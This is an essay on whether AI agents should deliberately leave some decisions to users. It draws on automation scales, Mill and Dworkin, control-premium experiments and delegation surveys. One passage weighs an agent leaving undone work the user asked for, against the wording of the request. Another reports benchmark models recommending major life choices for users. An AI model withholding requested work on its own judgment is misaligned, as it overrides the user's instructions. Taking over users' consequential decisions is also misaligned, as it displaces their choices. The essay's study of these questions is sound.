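# Should AI agents deliberately leave some decisions to users that they could make themselves?

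## The question and the terms it needs

AI agents are AI systems that use tools to act towards a goal a user has set. They search the web, compare prices, fill in forms, write messages and pay for things, and they can now make many everyday and professional decisions as well as their users or better. The question, which concerns both design and ethics, is whether an agent should leave some decisions to its user even though it could make them well, so that people keep control of their lives, keep their skills and can still oversee agents when it matters.

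A parent asks an agent to plan a week's holiday for a family of four. The agent has the dates, the budget, the family's calendar and a record of earlier trips. It could choose the flights, hotel, driving route and restaurants, pay for everything and deliver a finished itinerary without asking anything. If that itinerary would be good, perhaps better than one the parent would have made, does the agent still have a reason to leave some of the choices to the parent?

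Travel is a demanding test of the case for leaving decisions to users, because people are keen to hand it over. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults how much of various tasks they would want an AI system to do if it could do them completely. Travel had the highest average of the survey's nine areas of life, at 2.40 on a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it). In about 21% of the answers on travel, respondents wanted to hand over the entire task, and in about 10% they wanted to hand over nothing. The respondents were judging imagined scenarios, and most of them already liked AI, so the general public may be more reluctant.

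### Terms

A *reserved decision* is one that the agent could make well but deliberately leaves to the user, for the sake of the user's agency, skill or ability to supervise. *Agency* is a person's actual exercise of choice and control over what happens to them. For example, the agent might book the flights and the hotel, then give the parent a map, the driving times and some places worth a stop. It could also pick the route, but it leaves that to the parent because the parent may gain something by choosing.

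A *low-stakes decision* is one whose worst likely outcome is small and reversible. A restaurant booking usually qualifies, since the family can cancel the table or leave and eat elsewhere, but four non-refundable air fares do not. Whether a decision is low-stakes depends more on the circumstances than on the type of decision. If one of the children has a severe nut allergy, the choice of restaurant is no longer low-stakes. A hotel room with free cancellation is easy to undo only until the deadline passes. The software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also cared whether they could undo an agent's action and work out afterwards what had happened.

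*Approval* is a yes or no from the user to something the agent has already chosen, and it is easy to confuse with making the choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that decides to format a research report as a casual document in bullet points and asks the user to confirm. An agent with less independence might instead ask the user what the report most needs to contain. Each user answers one question, but the user who confirms the format need not have thought about any other format. On the family trip, "Shall I book this table for half past seven?" is a request for approval. If the agent instead lists four restaurants within walking distance, the parent makes a choice, but only among the restaurants the agent listed.

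*Supervision*, which many authors call oversight, means watching an agent's work, judging it, and stepping in or overruling the agent when needed. The parent supervises when she reads the itinerary, notices that it allows only forty minutes to change planes with two small children, and tells the agent to find another flight. Supervision can include approval, but a parent who taps "yes" without reading the itinerary has approved it without supervising.

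*Agent independence* is how much an agent does without input from a person. Feng, McDonald and Zhang call this "autonomy", but that word is clearer if kept for people, since philosophers use it for a person's capacity to decide and act on their own values. Feng and colleagues' main claim is that independence is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can build a very capable agent that consults its user before every action, or a modest one that runs unattended on simple tasks. If capability determined independence, there could be no reserved decisions, because an agent would make every decision it was able to make.

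### What a reserved decision is not

Agents turn to their users for other reasons too, and on the screen the resulting questions can look identical.

An agent may lack information about what the user wants. For example, the family's records may not show whether the children would rather swim or ride horses. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of the difficulties people have with agents, recommends that agents ask about preferences for the task at the start of a session. Such questions improve the result, and the agent has no reason to ask again once it has the answer. A reserved decision, by contrast, stays with the user even when the agent could predict the answer. If the records make it almost certain that the parent would take the coast road, the agent could choose that route itself, but it may still leave the choice to her.

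An agent may also ask because an action is risky or because it needs permission. For example, it checks that the parent agrees before spending the family's money on nonrefundable fares. *Let the Agent Do It?* distinguishes what an agent may do from what the user asked for. An agent with authority to spend up to a certain sum can stay within the limit and still buy something nobody wanted. Questions about permission protect the user from harm and from acts she never authorised, and she can end many of them by granting standing authority. But standing authority would not settle whether the agent should leave the choice of a restaurant to her, where little can go wrong and it already has permission to book.

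Finally, an agent may stop because it cannot do the task. For example, the hotel's website sends a security code to the parent's phone, or the booking form fails three times in a row. In one of Feng, McDonald and Zhang's examples, the agent meets a paywall and the user decides whether to obtain the article or skip it. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* sensibly advises agents to detect repeated failures and hand over control when they stall. But the parent who then takes over is doing something the agent could not do, so the agent has not deliberately left her a decision.

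A thought experiment helps to tell these cases apart. Suppose the agent has complete information about the family's wishes, full permission to act and no technical obstacle. If it would still leave the route to the parent, the route is a reserved decision. In practice, an agent often has mixed reasons for asking. It may ask about the restaurant partly because its records are incomplete and partly because the parent enjoys choosing.

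The distinction matters more as agents improve. Better memory removes questions about preferences, and better tools remove the hand-overs that follow a failure. Users then lose any practice or sense of control these interruptions gave them, unless someone deliberately designs the agent to provide it.

### Why the question is practical in late 2026

A common measure of what AI agents can do is the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability, often 50%. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed the length of task that leading models could complete doubling every four months.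 In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated those results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using tasks that take people far longer, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their exact length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even with that uncertainty, the length of a job such as arranging a family holiday, which might take a careful person an evening or two, is becoming less of an obstacle for agents.

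The tasks behind the time horizon are largely software tasks, and models also do less well where success is a matter of judgment. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. On ShellBench, a benchmark built from more than ten million anonymised real interactions, the most advanced everyday agents failed more than a third of the time, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI向全球ChatGPT Plus用户推送智能体Dots，支持自动盯降价与授权付款* (2026). So an agent should leave many decisions to its user because it would make them badly. The question of reserved decisions concerns those it could make competently, and their number is growing quickly.

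Agents of this kind have also reached ordinary consumers. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced personal agents called dots, which can make travel arrangements and schedule meetings. In CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, the company's chief executive compares delegating to a dot with delegating to a chief of staff. The comparison is apt, since a chief of staff also decides which matters reach the boss. On 2 December the company opened dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes agents that look for ways to help before the user asks. For example, a dot may notice that a television bought a few weeks earlier is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, start a refund request. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users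 worldwide*, reports that dots can also make purchases with the user's approval and will soon have their own email addresses. A parent with such a subscription could already hand over much of the family trip.

### Two rules for dividing decisions

Most people who think about this division conclude that users should delegate small decisions and keep large ones, because human attention is scarce and errors in large matters do more harm. Wheeler and her colleagues begin their survey report with an invented user, Maya, who taps to let an agent rebook a cheaper flight and to approve its dinner recipe, but hesitates when it offers to adjust her blood-pressure medication. For work with many lower-stakes decisions, Feng, McDonald and Zhang recommend agents that ask the user only for approval, because these agents save the user time and mental effort and their mistakes do little damage.

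At least one test of AI assistants applies the same rule. In part of *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a simulated user asks a model to make an important life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says they will act on the answer. The test measures whether the model leaves the decision with the user. Models did so consistently in early trials, so the researchers made the requests harder to resist by adding reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress. The test has no counterpart for small decisions, and the usual rule does not require one.

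The other rule also keeps the large decisions with the parent, but it has her keep some of the small ones too, so that she stays able to handle the large ones. She still considers what would happen if a decision went wrong, as under the usual rule, but she also considers what making it herself would do for her later. She might plan one day's driving, even though the agent's plan would have been fine, so that she knows something about the roads and distances if the week goes badly.

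Feng, McDonald and Zhang already describe something close to this second rule for agents. They note that users may find intrinsic value in doing some tasks themselves, even when the agent could automate them, and that an agent can help people build skill by passing selected tasks back. Their example is a language learner who practises instead of letting the agent produce full translations. Unlike the parent, who wants a holiday, that learner wants to acquire an ability and has presumably said so.

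### The supervision argument

One argument for reserved decisions starts from the need for human supervision. It has five premises.

1. People will have to supervise agents on some consequential matters.
2. Supervising well takes skill and knowledge of the situation.
3. Both fade if the agent decides everything.
4. Making some low-stakes decisions maintains them.
5. The gain exceeds the cost, and no cheaper means does as well.

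If all five are true, agents should reserve some low-stakes decisions for their users.

Suppose that on the fourth day of the holiday a storm closes the coast road, and the agent proposes an evening drive over a mountain pass. According to Premise 1, a person will sometimes have to judge a proposal like this. Someone could deny that premise by predicting that agents will become so reliable that human checks add nothing, or that other AI systems will do the checking. Under Premise 2, the parent needs skill, such as reading a map and estimating how long a drive will take. She also needs knowledge of the situation, including where the family is staying that night, which bookings she can still move, and how tired the children are.

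Premise 3 therefore covers two processes that run at different speeds. Skill may take months or years of disuse to fade, but a parent who has let the agent run the whole holiday may lack knowledge of the situation by the fourth day. Premise 4 depends on what psychologists call transfer, in which skill gained on one task carries over to another. Choosing restaurants would have to leave the parent better prepared to judge a mountain drive, or the agent would have to reserve decisions more like the consequential ones. Premise 5 compares reserved decisions with alternatives such as a short briefing each morning or occasional practice. Reserved decisions would have to achieve more than these relative to their drawbacks, which include the time they take the parent and any choices she makes that are worse than the agent's would have been.

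### The agency argument

The other argument does not depend on anything going wrong. It has three premises.

- **A.** Deciding has value for a person apart from the outcome.
- **B.** Some low-stakes decisions carry that value.
- **C.** An agent may protect that value when the user has not asked it to.

The trip might include a grandmother's birthday dinner for which the parent and the agent would pick the same restaurant. The food and the bill would be the same either way, but according to premise A, something may still be missing if the agent picks. *HumanAgencyBench* draws on a related idea from philosophy, "sourcehood", the extent to which a person is the ultimate source of their own actions, but its test applies the idea to consequential decisions. Premise B extends the value in premise A to small decisions. Someone could accept A for decisions about marriage and career but find it absurd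 for dinner.

Premise C is about whether the agent may act on all this. If the parent had said "leave the restaurants to me", the agent would only be following an instruction. But she asked for a finished plan, and the agent leaves part of it for her to decide. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a proposal for agents that strengthen human agency over the long term, would count an agent as failing in one respect if it completed the task but replaced the user's own reasoning or made the user more dependent on it. The paper adjusts this standard to the setting, and for a low-risk scheduling assistant it asks for only a light check on whether the user's own abilities grow. Neither the standard nor the adjustment settles whether an agent may act on such a standard against the plain wording of a request.

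The two arguments can favour leaving different decisions to the user. The supervision argument favours having the parent plan the driving route, even if she finds it tedious, because doing so might prepare her for the closed road. The agency argument favours letting her choose the restaurant for the birthday dinner, even if the choice teaches her nothing she could use to check an agent's work.

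## Scales of automation and where the decision sits

Engineers were dividing decisions between people and machines decades before AI agents existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied underwater vehicles that people control from a distance, and they proposed a ten-level scale for how much of the work a computer does. Later authors reworded it. In the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a report on automation for US air traffic controllers, the levels are roughly these:

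1. The person makes every decision and takes every action without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.
7. The computer acts, then always tells the person.
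8. The computer acts, and tells the person only if she asks.
9. The computer acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and ignores the person.

The choice passes from person to machine between levels 3 and 4. At level 3, a parent who receives three hotels has to compare them and pick one. If the agent suggests a single hotel, as at level 4, it has already done the comparing, and she can accept the suggestion or start looking for herself. Level 4 is a borderline case, because a parent who treats the suggestion as one idea among several is still choosing.

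At level 5 the computer acts only if the person says yes, whereas at level 6 it acts unless she says no in time. If the parent is on a flight with her phone off, she lands without a hotel at level 5, but at level 6 the computer has booked one she has never seen. From level 7 up, the computer always chooses and acts, and the levels differ mainly in what the person finds out. A reserved decision therefore belongs at the bottom of the scale, below level 5, even though the person still has to say yes at that level.

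### Four stages of a task

The ten levels combine several kinds of work. A controller's display might hide irrelevant aircraft and calculate when two others will come close, but leave the controller to decide what to tell the pilots. The National Research Council concluded that the scale best fits the selection of decisions and actions, and it used a separate scale for gathering information. It treated carrying out an action as either manual or automated. For example, a controller can speak a recommended instruction to the pilot over the radio or send it with a single keystroke.

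*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, making a decision, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

For the family's hotel, gathering means finding out which hotels have a room for four. Analysis means working out the full price with parking and breakfast, and the driving time to the beach. Then someone selects a hotel, and someone fills in the form and pays. An agent can do everything except the selecting, which the parent does. Reserved decisions therefore take less effort than they first appear to, because the parent can hand over the tedious work around a choice and still make the choice.

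An agent meant only to analyse options can easily end up selecting one by accident. If it gives each hotel a score out of 100 and sorts the list, a parent who always takes the top one has in effect let the agent select. Filtering raises a similar problem. The National Research Council describes displays that grey out less relevant items and displays that remove irrelevant ones. A parent can still pick a greyed-out hotel for a reason the agent did not consider, such as having stayed there as a child, but she will probably never think of a hotel the agent has removed.

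### Five roles for the user

The older scales describe the machine's share of the work. Feng and colleagues instead describe the user's role while the agent works. In their example, an agent can browse the web, run code and write documents on a computer it shares with its user. She asks it to help her make sense of how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out. They keep the agent and the request the same and vary only the user's role.

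As an *operator*, the user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms when she opens a browser and summarises a report when she asks. As a *collaborator*, she shares the work with the agent. She might let it read the reports while she forms hypotheses and analyses the data, and she can take over its part at any time.

As a *consultant*, she leaves the planning and most of the work to the agent, which asks her which areas of the literature to explore more deeply. She can pause it and request changes, but she may be unable to edit its work directly. As an *approver*, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. It picks the datasets itself. As an *observer*, she can read a log of the agent's actions and switch the agent off, but she cannot redirect it.

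The example supports Feng and colleagues' claim that independence is a design decision separate from capability. The operator's agent has the same model and tools as the observer's, so the difference between them comes from their developers' decisions. Feng and colleagues accept that capability can influence independence, and an agent that often fails at a task is poorly suited to doing it unattended. But developers don't have to give the user a smaller role when an agent becomes more capable.

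Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues had already drawn a similar distinction in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013), between a machine's self-sufficiency, meaning its ability to manage without help, and its self-directedness, meaning its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more for themselves than NASA let them do. Because a failure would have been so costly, a large team of engineers directed them closely.

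Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance and treat it as an error, the opposite of trusting a machine beyond its abilities. This challenges the case for reserved decisions, because an agent that could choose the hotel well but leaves the choice to the parent is, like the rovers, doing less than it can. NASA's reason was fear of failure. A low-stakes reserved decision needs a different reason, because the agent would probably decide well and the family could undo a mistake.

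Separating independence from capability also complicates testing. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks without a user's help, then adding help in steps until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The least help that gets it there determines its level. But an agent that waits for the parent to pick a hotel and an agent that cannot find one would both fail the unaided round. Under their proposal, the user records what she does in the later rounds. To tell the two agents apart, evaluators would have to check that record and work out whether each agent had needed her to do it.

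### The family's hotel on the three scales

The table places six ways of booking the hotel on the three scales. The second column gives the level from 1 to 10, the next four show who is responsible for each stage, and the last gives the parent's role.

| Arrangement | Level | Gathers | Analyses | Selects | Carries out | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parent searches and books; the agent summarises reviews when she asks | 1 | Parent | Both | Parent | Parent | Operator |
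| The agent lists every hotel within budget; the parent compares them and books one | 2 | Agent | Parent | Parent | Parent | Collaborator |
| The agent proposes three hotels; the parent picks one and the agent books it | 3 | Agent | Agent | Parent, from three | Agent | Consultant |
| The agent picks a hotel and books it once the parent approves | 5 | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent, after a yes | Approver |
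| The agent picks a hotel and books it unless the parent objects within an hour | 6 | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent, unless she objects | Between approver and observer |
| The agent books a hotel and tells the parent afterwards | 7 | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent | Observer |

Some of these placements are debatable. For example, level 1 allows no help, but summaries of reviews are a kind of help. In the last row, the parent can still ring the hotel and cancel, so she has more control than an observer in the strict sense.

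The parent's preferences count for more when she picks from three hotels than when she approves one, though the third and fourth rows can feel much the same to her, since she taps once either way and may end up with the same hotel. If she slightly prefers the lake to the old town, she will pick the hotel by the lake when it is among the three. That preference makes no difference when the agent shows her only the hotel in the old town, because it is not strong enough to make her refuse. If she would have approved any of the three when offered it alone, the agent has chosen the hotel.

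Rejecting an agent's proposal can give the user a choice. In the research example, a user who rejects the proposed report format gets others to choose from. But she sees them only after rejecting the first, and Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" by approvers among the problems that developers still have to solve.

### Who sets the division of work

A division of work may also change over time, and someone has to control the change. Under *static* allocation, the designer permanently fixes who does what, as with an agent that always leaves restaurants to the parent. Bradshaw and colleagues recount that early researchers tried to list the general strengths of people and machines and assign functions accordingly. But how well a person or machine suits a task varies with the time and the situation, and researchers then looked for divisions that could change.

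Under *adaptive* allocation, the system passes a task between person and machine, either on a schedule or in response to performance. The agent might give the parent every third day's route to plan, or hand her the next route after she has approved four itineraries without opening them. Psychologists have tested whether handing tasks back like this helps people notice a machine's failures. Under *user-adjustable* allocation, the user changes who decides what. On the fourth evening, the parent might tell the agent to handle all the restaurants until the family is home. A user in the approver role can do something similar before the work starts by specifying which actions need her approval.

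The two arguments for reserving decisions support different ways of allocating them. User-adjustable allocation suits the agency argument, since the parent also controls which decisions she makes. But she may hand everything over on the first tiring day and never take it back, and then she loses the practice that the supervision argument depends on. Adaptive allocation could protect that practice, but the system would then determine what she has to do herself. As a compromise, the agent could follow a schedule that the parent can change or switch off.

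### The dispute over levels

The main objection to levels is that a single job can divide work between a person and a computer in several ways. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, raises this objection in discussing uncrewed vehicles. The board's task force reviewed many department-funded studies of levels and judged them unhelpful to designers, even counter-productive. A vehicle performs several functions at once, and some may need a person's decision while the computer handles the rest. The vehicle is then at more than one level, and the mixture can change from one phase of a mission to the next. The task force also thought that levels had focused designers on the machine rather than on how it works with people. It recommended abandoning levels and deciding explicitly, for each cognitive function,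 what the person and the computer each do.

The family trip mixes levels in the same way. In one afternoon the agent might move the car-hire pick-up by an hour without asking, offer three hotels for the next night, and wait for approval before buying ferry tickets. No single level describes that afternoon, and an average of the levels would not show which decisions were left to the parent.

Bradshaw and colleagues agree with the recommendation and add other reasons. They argue that it is not always clear which of two arrangements is at the higher level, since a machine can have little self-sufficiency but a great deal of self-directedness. Thinking in levels also leads designers to treat activities as a sequence, when people and machines work at the same time and depend on each other, so automating one part of a job changes the other parts.

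Whether a reserved decision is worth anything to the user can depend on when the agent leaves it to them. Suppose the agent has already booked the hotels for Tuesday and Thursday and planned the drives between them. It then offers the parent three hotels for Wednesday, all in the same small town. Her choice counts as level 3, but the agent's earlier bookings have settled most of what she might have cared about.

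Defenders of levels can reply that the critics are attacking a misuse. The National Research Council warned in 1998 that its scales were qualitative and "not intended to be dimensional, ordinal representations". The Defense Science Board itself, in a passage that Bradshaw and colleagues quote, blames part of the trouble on people who misread Sheridan's levels to mean that a vehicle operates at only one level. Parasuraman and colleagues had already let each stage have its own level, and a designer can go further and give each decision its own.

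The reply works when levels are used only to describe an arrangement, but it is weaker when researchers use them to predict how people will behave. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with fellow researcher David Kaber that existing models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The models' predictions can then differ from what researchers observe in practice.

Description is enough for reserved decisions, because we can ask who compared the options and who picked in any one decision without assigning the whole agent a level. The objection has more force against the certificates Feng and colleagues propose, on which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. If a certificate limited the travel agent to the approver level, the parent still would not know which of the trip's choices the agent would make before asking for her approval.

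### What the scales leave open

None of these schemes gives a reason to leave the parent the choice of hotel rather than the choice of airport car park. Feng and colleagues call their account "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and leave open when an agent should consult its user. By contrast, Parasuraman and colleagues offer their model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. They also point out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. But a designer cannot work out those changes from the levels alone, so she needs separate evidence of how a given division of work affects the people involved, and a view about which effects matter.

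The National Research Council's rule is that riskier and more uncertain tasks should stay at lower levels of automation. Handing an aircraft over to another controller has predictable consequences, so a computer can safely make that decision. An instruction to a pilot is less certain, because the pilot may be unable to follow it or may follow it incorrectly. The rule limits automation where the stakes are high, but it would let an agent choose every hotel and restaurant on the family's trip.

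The same report recommends automating what people do badly, such as watching for rare events, and making use of what they do well, such as solving problems creatively. Once an agent chooses hotels as well as the parent does, that principle gives it no reason to leave the choice to her, so any reason has to come from what choosing does for her.

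## What people lose when a good decision is made for them

The family eats the grandmother's birthday dinner at the same restaurant whether the parent or the agent picks it. Premise A of the agency argument implies that the parent still loses something when the agent picks. If so, the loss must come from not having made the decision. Philosophers often describe such losses as losses of autonomy.

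### Autonomy, agency and getting what one wants

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, set out the two usual conditions for autonomy. *Competence* means having the mental capacities that practical reasoning needs, such as memory, imagination, planning and self-control. *Authenticity* means that a person's motives and values are her own, free of distortion or illegitimate outside influence. A parent who cannot compare two hotels because the cancellation terms baffle her lacks competence in that decision. If she compares them skilfully but wants the more expensive one only because a booking site has pushed luxury hotels at her for weeks, she lacks authenticity. Buijsman and colleagues add that a person can lose autonomy in one area of life and keep it in others.

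Autonomy is a capacity, whereas agency is the exercise of choice and control. When the agent books the dinner, the parent exercises no agency over where the family eats, but she can still choose a restaurant as well as she could the day before. One delegated dinner therefore barely affects her autonomy, but years of them might reduce it if she forgot how to choose or came to want whatever the agent usually booked.

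Having many options is also different, because an agent that lists forty restaurants instead of four does not make the parent a better judge of restaurants or surer of what she values. She can also get what she wants without exercising any agency, as she does at the birthday dinner, and Premise A depends on that possibility. If getting what one wants were all that mattered, an agent that predicted her wishes perfectly would take nothing from her.

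### Mill's case for choosing and Dworkin's doubt

The best-known argument for premise A is in the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. He argues that people exercise perception, judgment and even moral preference only when they make a choice. Someone who follows a custom just because it is the custom makes no choice, and so gets no practice in telling what is best or in wanting it. Mill compares these powers to muscles, which improve only with use. He grants that such a person might be led along a good path and kept out of harm, but asks what that person's "comparative worth as a human being" would be. He imagines machines in human form that build houses, grow corn, try legal cases and say prayers, and thinks it would be a considerable loss to replace people with them.

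On this account, choosing benefits the parent even if the restaurant is mediocre, as premise A requires. Mill gives less support to premise B, that some low-stakes decisions carry this value. Our faculties, like muscles, may need regular exercise without needing every available exercise. A parent who hands over the restaurant choices and spends the evening deciding whether to change jobs is using the same faculties, probably harder. Mill was also worried mainly about people who let the world choose their "plan of life" for them, which is a much larger matter than a week of restaurants. His defenders can reply that most people face few large decisions, so they would get little exercise without small ones. Whether that reply works depends on evidence about how people lose abilities.

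In *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982), the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued that an extra choice can leave a person worse off, because finding out about the options takes time and effort, and because people who could have chosen become responsible for what happens. If the agent asks the parent to pick the birthday restaurant and the grandmother hates it, the parent has to answer for the choice. Dworkin accepted that choice can matter apart from its results, but he traced much of that value to being recognised as capable of running one's own life. Relatives who never let an adult order her own food deny her that recognition, but a friend who once orders for the whole table does not.

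Mill and Dworkin can both be right, because some choosing may be good for a person even though more is not always better. If so, the size of the benefit matters.

### What people will pay to decide

Economists have tried to measure how much people value making a decision for its own sake. This is difficult because people usually have other reasons to keep a decision. They expect to make it better than anyone else would, or they distrust whoever would make it instead. An experiment has to remove those reasons and see whether people still want to decide.

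Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, gave participants the right to make a decision about a project and let them delegate it to a partner. Whoever decided chose between two versions of the project and paid for effort that made success more likely. Before delegating, participants had to state the least effort they would require from their partner. At that level, keeping the decision and delegating it should have been equally attractive. Each option amounted to a gamble with definite odds and payoffs, and participants later put a price on the same two gambles with no decision attached. If they had cared only about money, the prices would have matched. On average, they valued the gamble from delegating more highly, so they had required better odds to give up the decision than money alone would justify.

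Korting (2019) reports in *Taking a Load Off* that this premium was between 18% and 26% in the two decisions where the partners' interests did not conflict. Those decisions are the closest to the parent's, since a well-designed agent has no interest of its own in where the family eats. The premium shrank as the partners' interests diverged. Korting suggests that fairness partly explains this, because someone who kept the decision might then have to impose a worse result on her partner.

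In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) asked participants to bet either that they would answer one quiz question correctly or that a partner would answer a different one correctly. Participants had estimated the chance of each correct answer before they knew about the bets, which let the researchers separate a wish for control from overconfidence. If participants had maximised their expected winnings based on their own estimates, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the decisions. They did so in 64.9%. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected winnings to keep control.

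People varied widely around that average. *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012), an earlier version of the paper with somewhat different figures, reports that the most common premium was zero. More than a quarter of participants would pay to keep control, and some would pay to avoid it. The researchers also told some participants more about their partner's ability and the difficulty of the partner's question. They found little evidence that this reduced the premium, so a dislike of the unknown probably does not explain it.

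Korting's experiment copies a choice some households face. Suppose a family would pay up to $3 for an hour of air conditioning on a hot afternoon and normally pays $0.75. On one day in ten, electricity is in short supply. Under one contract, the power company switches the air conditioner off on those days. Under the other, it raises the price to $3.35, and the family, which won't pay that, switches the machine off itself. The house is equally hot and the bill is the same either way, so a family that cares only about results should value the contracts equally.

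In the laboratory, participants did word-search puzzles in 30 seconds and could pay for 60. Korting offered them gambles that might remove the option of paying for extra time, and asked what flat fee they would accept instead. She compared their answers with the fee that someone indifferent to control would accept. For a person who is neutral about risk, that fee is

(1 − *p*) × *c* + *p* × *W*,

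where *p* is the chance of losing the option, *c* is the normal price and *W* is the most the person would pay for the extra time. With the family's figures, it is 0.9 × $0.75 + 0.1 × $3, or about $0.98. Participants' fees were on average 9% to 32% above the benchmark, which for the family would mean roughly $1.06 to $1.29. About three-quarters of participants had a positive average premium.

The premium in dollars rose almost in proportion to the stakes, so it would be small for small decisions, which is a difficulty for premise B. Suppose choosing a restaurant well is worth $20 to the family. If the percentages from Owens and colleagues and from Korting applied here, the parent would value making the choice herself at between $1.60 and $6.40. Ten minutes of comparing menus would cost her $3.33 if her time is worth $20 an hour. On these figures, some people should choose their own restaurant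 and others should let the agent do it.

The percentages may not apply outside these experiments, because the participants were deciding about money in a laboratory, and in the quiz they were keeping control of their own performance as well as of a choice. Willingness to pay for something also doesn't prove that it is good for the buyer. The reasons Korting's participants gave suggest that they overestimated how much keeping an option open would improve their results. But Owens and colleagues point out that when someone accepts a loss to keep control, it is harder to say she is worse off than when she loses through overconfidence.

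### What people say they want to keep

The survey by Wheeler and colleagues is more directly relevant to AI agents. The table shows the survey's average answer for each of nine areas of life, on a scale from 0 (the AI does none of the task) to 4 (the AI does all of it).

| Area of life | Average share people would hand over |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 |
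| Household and home | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

Mental health stood out because in 31.8% of the answers about it, people wanted an AI to do none of the task, about three times the share for travel. High stakes might explain that, but not why creative work, which included designing games as a personal project, scored slightly below medicine.

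The survey also asked how worried people would be that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI could do the whole task. People who worried more wanted to hand over less, even after Wheeler and colleagues controlled for trust, expected savings and other factors. This is the survey's most direct evidence for premise A, but the link is weak. Each extra point of worry on a five-point scale was associated with a drop of 0.077 in the share people would hand over, while an extra point of trust in the AI was associated with a rise of 0.473, about six times as large. With the same controls, there was no detectable link between that share and how much the task affected people's long-term well-being or identity.

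Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted at least some AI help to describe how it should work. Many described an agent that does much of the task while the person stays involved, but only 8.8% of usable answers explicitly included a review, a choice or the final say for the person. Some of these respondents wanted to approve the agent's choice rather than make it themselves. One would let an AI find appointment times but wanted it to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

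These are stated preferences about imagined agents, and people may change their minds after good or bad experiences with real ones. The averages also combine very different tasks. Travel included tracking down a lost suitcase, writing a packing list and finding a restaurant, so someone eager to hand over the suitcase search might still want to choose where to eat. People also said only how much of a task they would hand over, so their answers don't show whether they wanted to keep the searching, the choosing or the paying.

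*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), by Shao, Zope and colleagues, is a larger study of paid work. Wheeler and colleagues report that it covered 844 tasks in 104 US occupations and that workers most often preferred an equal partnership with the AI. For nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary. Reserved decisions are this kind of involvement, wanted but not technically necessary. But unlike the parent, workers may need to stay involved to keep their jobs.

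### Whether the case for important decisions reaches small ones

*HumanAgencyBench* tests whether models leave important life decisions to users, and the reasons for that test might also apply to small decisions. In one example, a user with early breast cancer has four days to choose between two operations. She asks the model to choose and says she will tell her surgeons whatever it decides. Across 25 models released up to August 2025, the average score on this test was 39.2%. Models typically expressed hesitation but then recommended a course of action.

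One reason for the test is that users shouldn't rely on current models for consequential decisions after one short conversation. That reason doesn't apply to the birthday dinner, where the agent chooses well and little can go wrong. It will also weaken for larger decisions as models improve.

Another reason, sourcehood, has no such limit. If the agent picks the restaurant, the parent is a little less the source of the family's eating there, even if the food is good. But the same reasoning would count against taking a waiter's advice. The parent is also still the source of much else, since she decided to take the holiday, invite her mother and celebrate the birthday. Sourcehood gives a small decision some value, but probably very little unless the decision expresses something the person cares about.

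The researchers also considered a test for low-risk cases. They gave a model tedious but harmless instructions, such as making an edit, undoing it and making it again, and counted literal obedience as support for the user's agency. They dropped the test because it was hard to automate realistically. By its standard, an agent told to plan the whole holiday would support the parent's agency by doing so.

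In a later check on nine models from 2026, the researchers compared two standing instructions. One told the model to support the user's autonomy and not take control of important decisions, and the other told it to follow requests directly and efficiently. Scores for deferring averaged 30.1 percentage points higher under the autonomy instruction, the largest gap for any of the six behaviours tested. Part of that gap is just models following the instruction, but it also means that whoever writes the instructions largely determines how often a model leaves a decision to its user.

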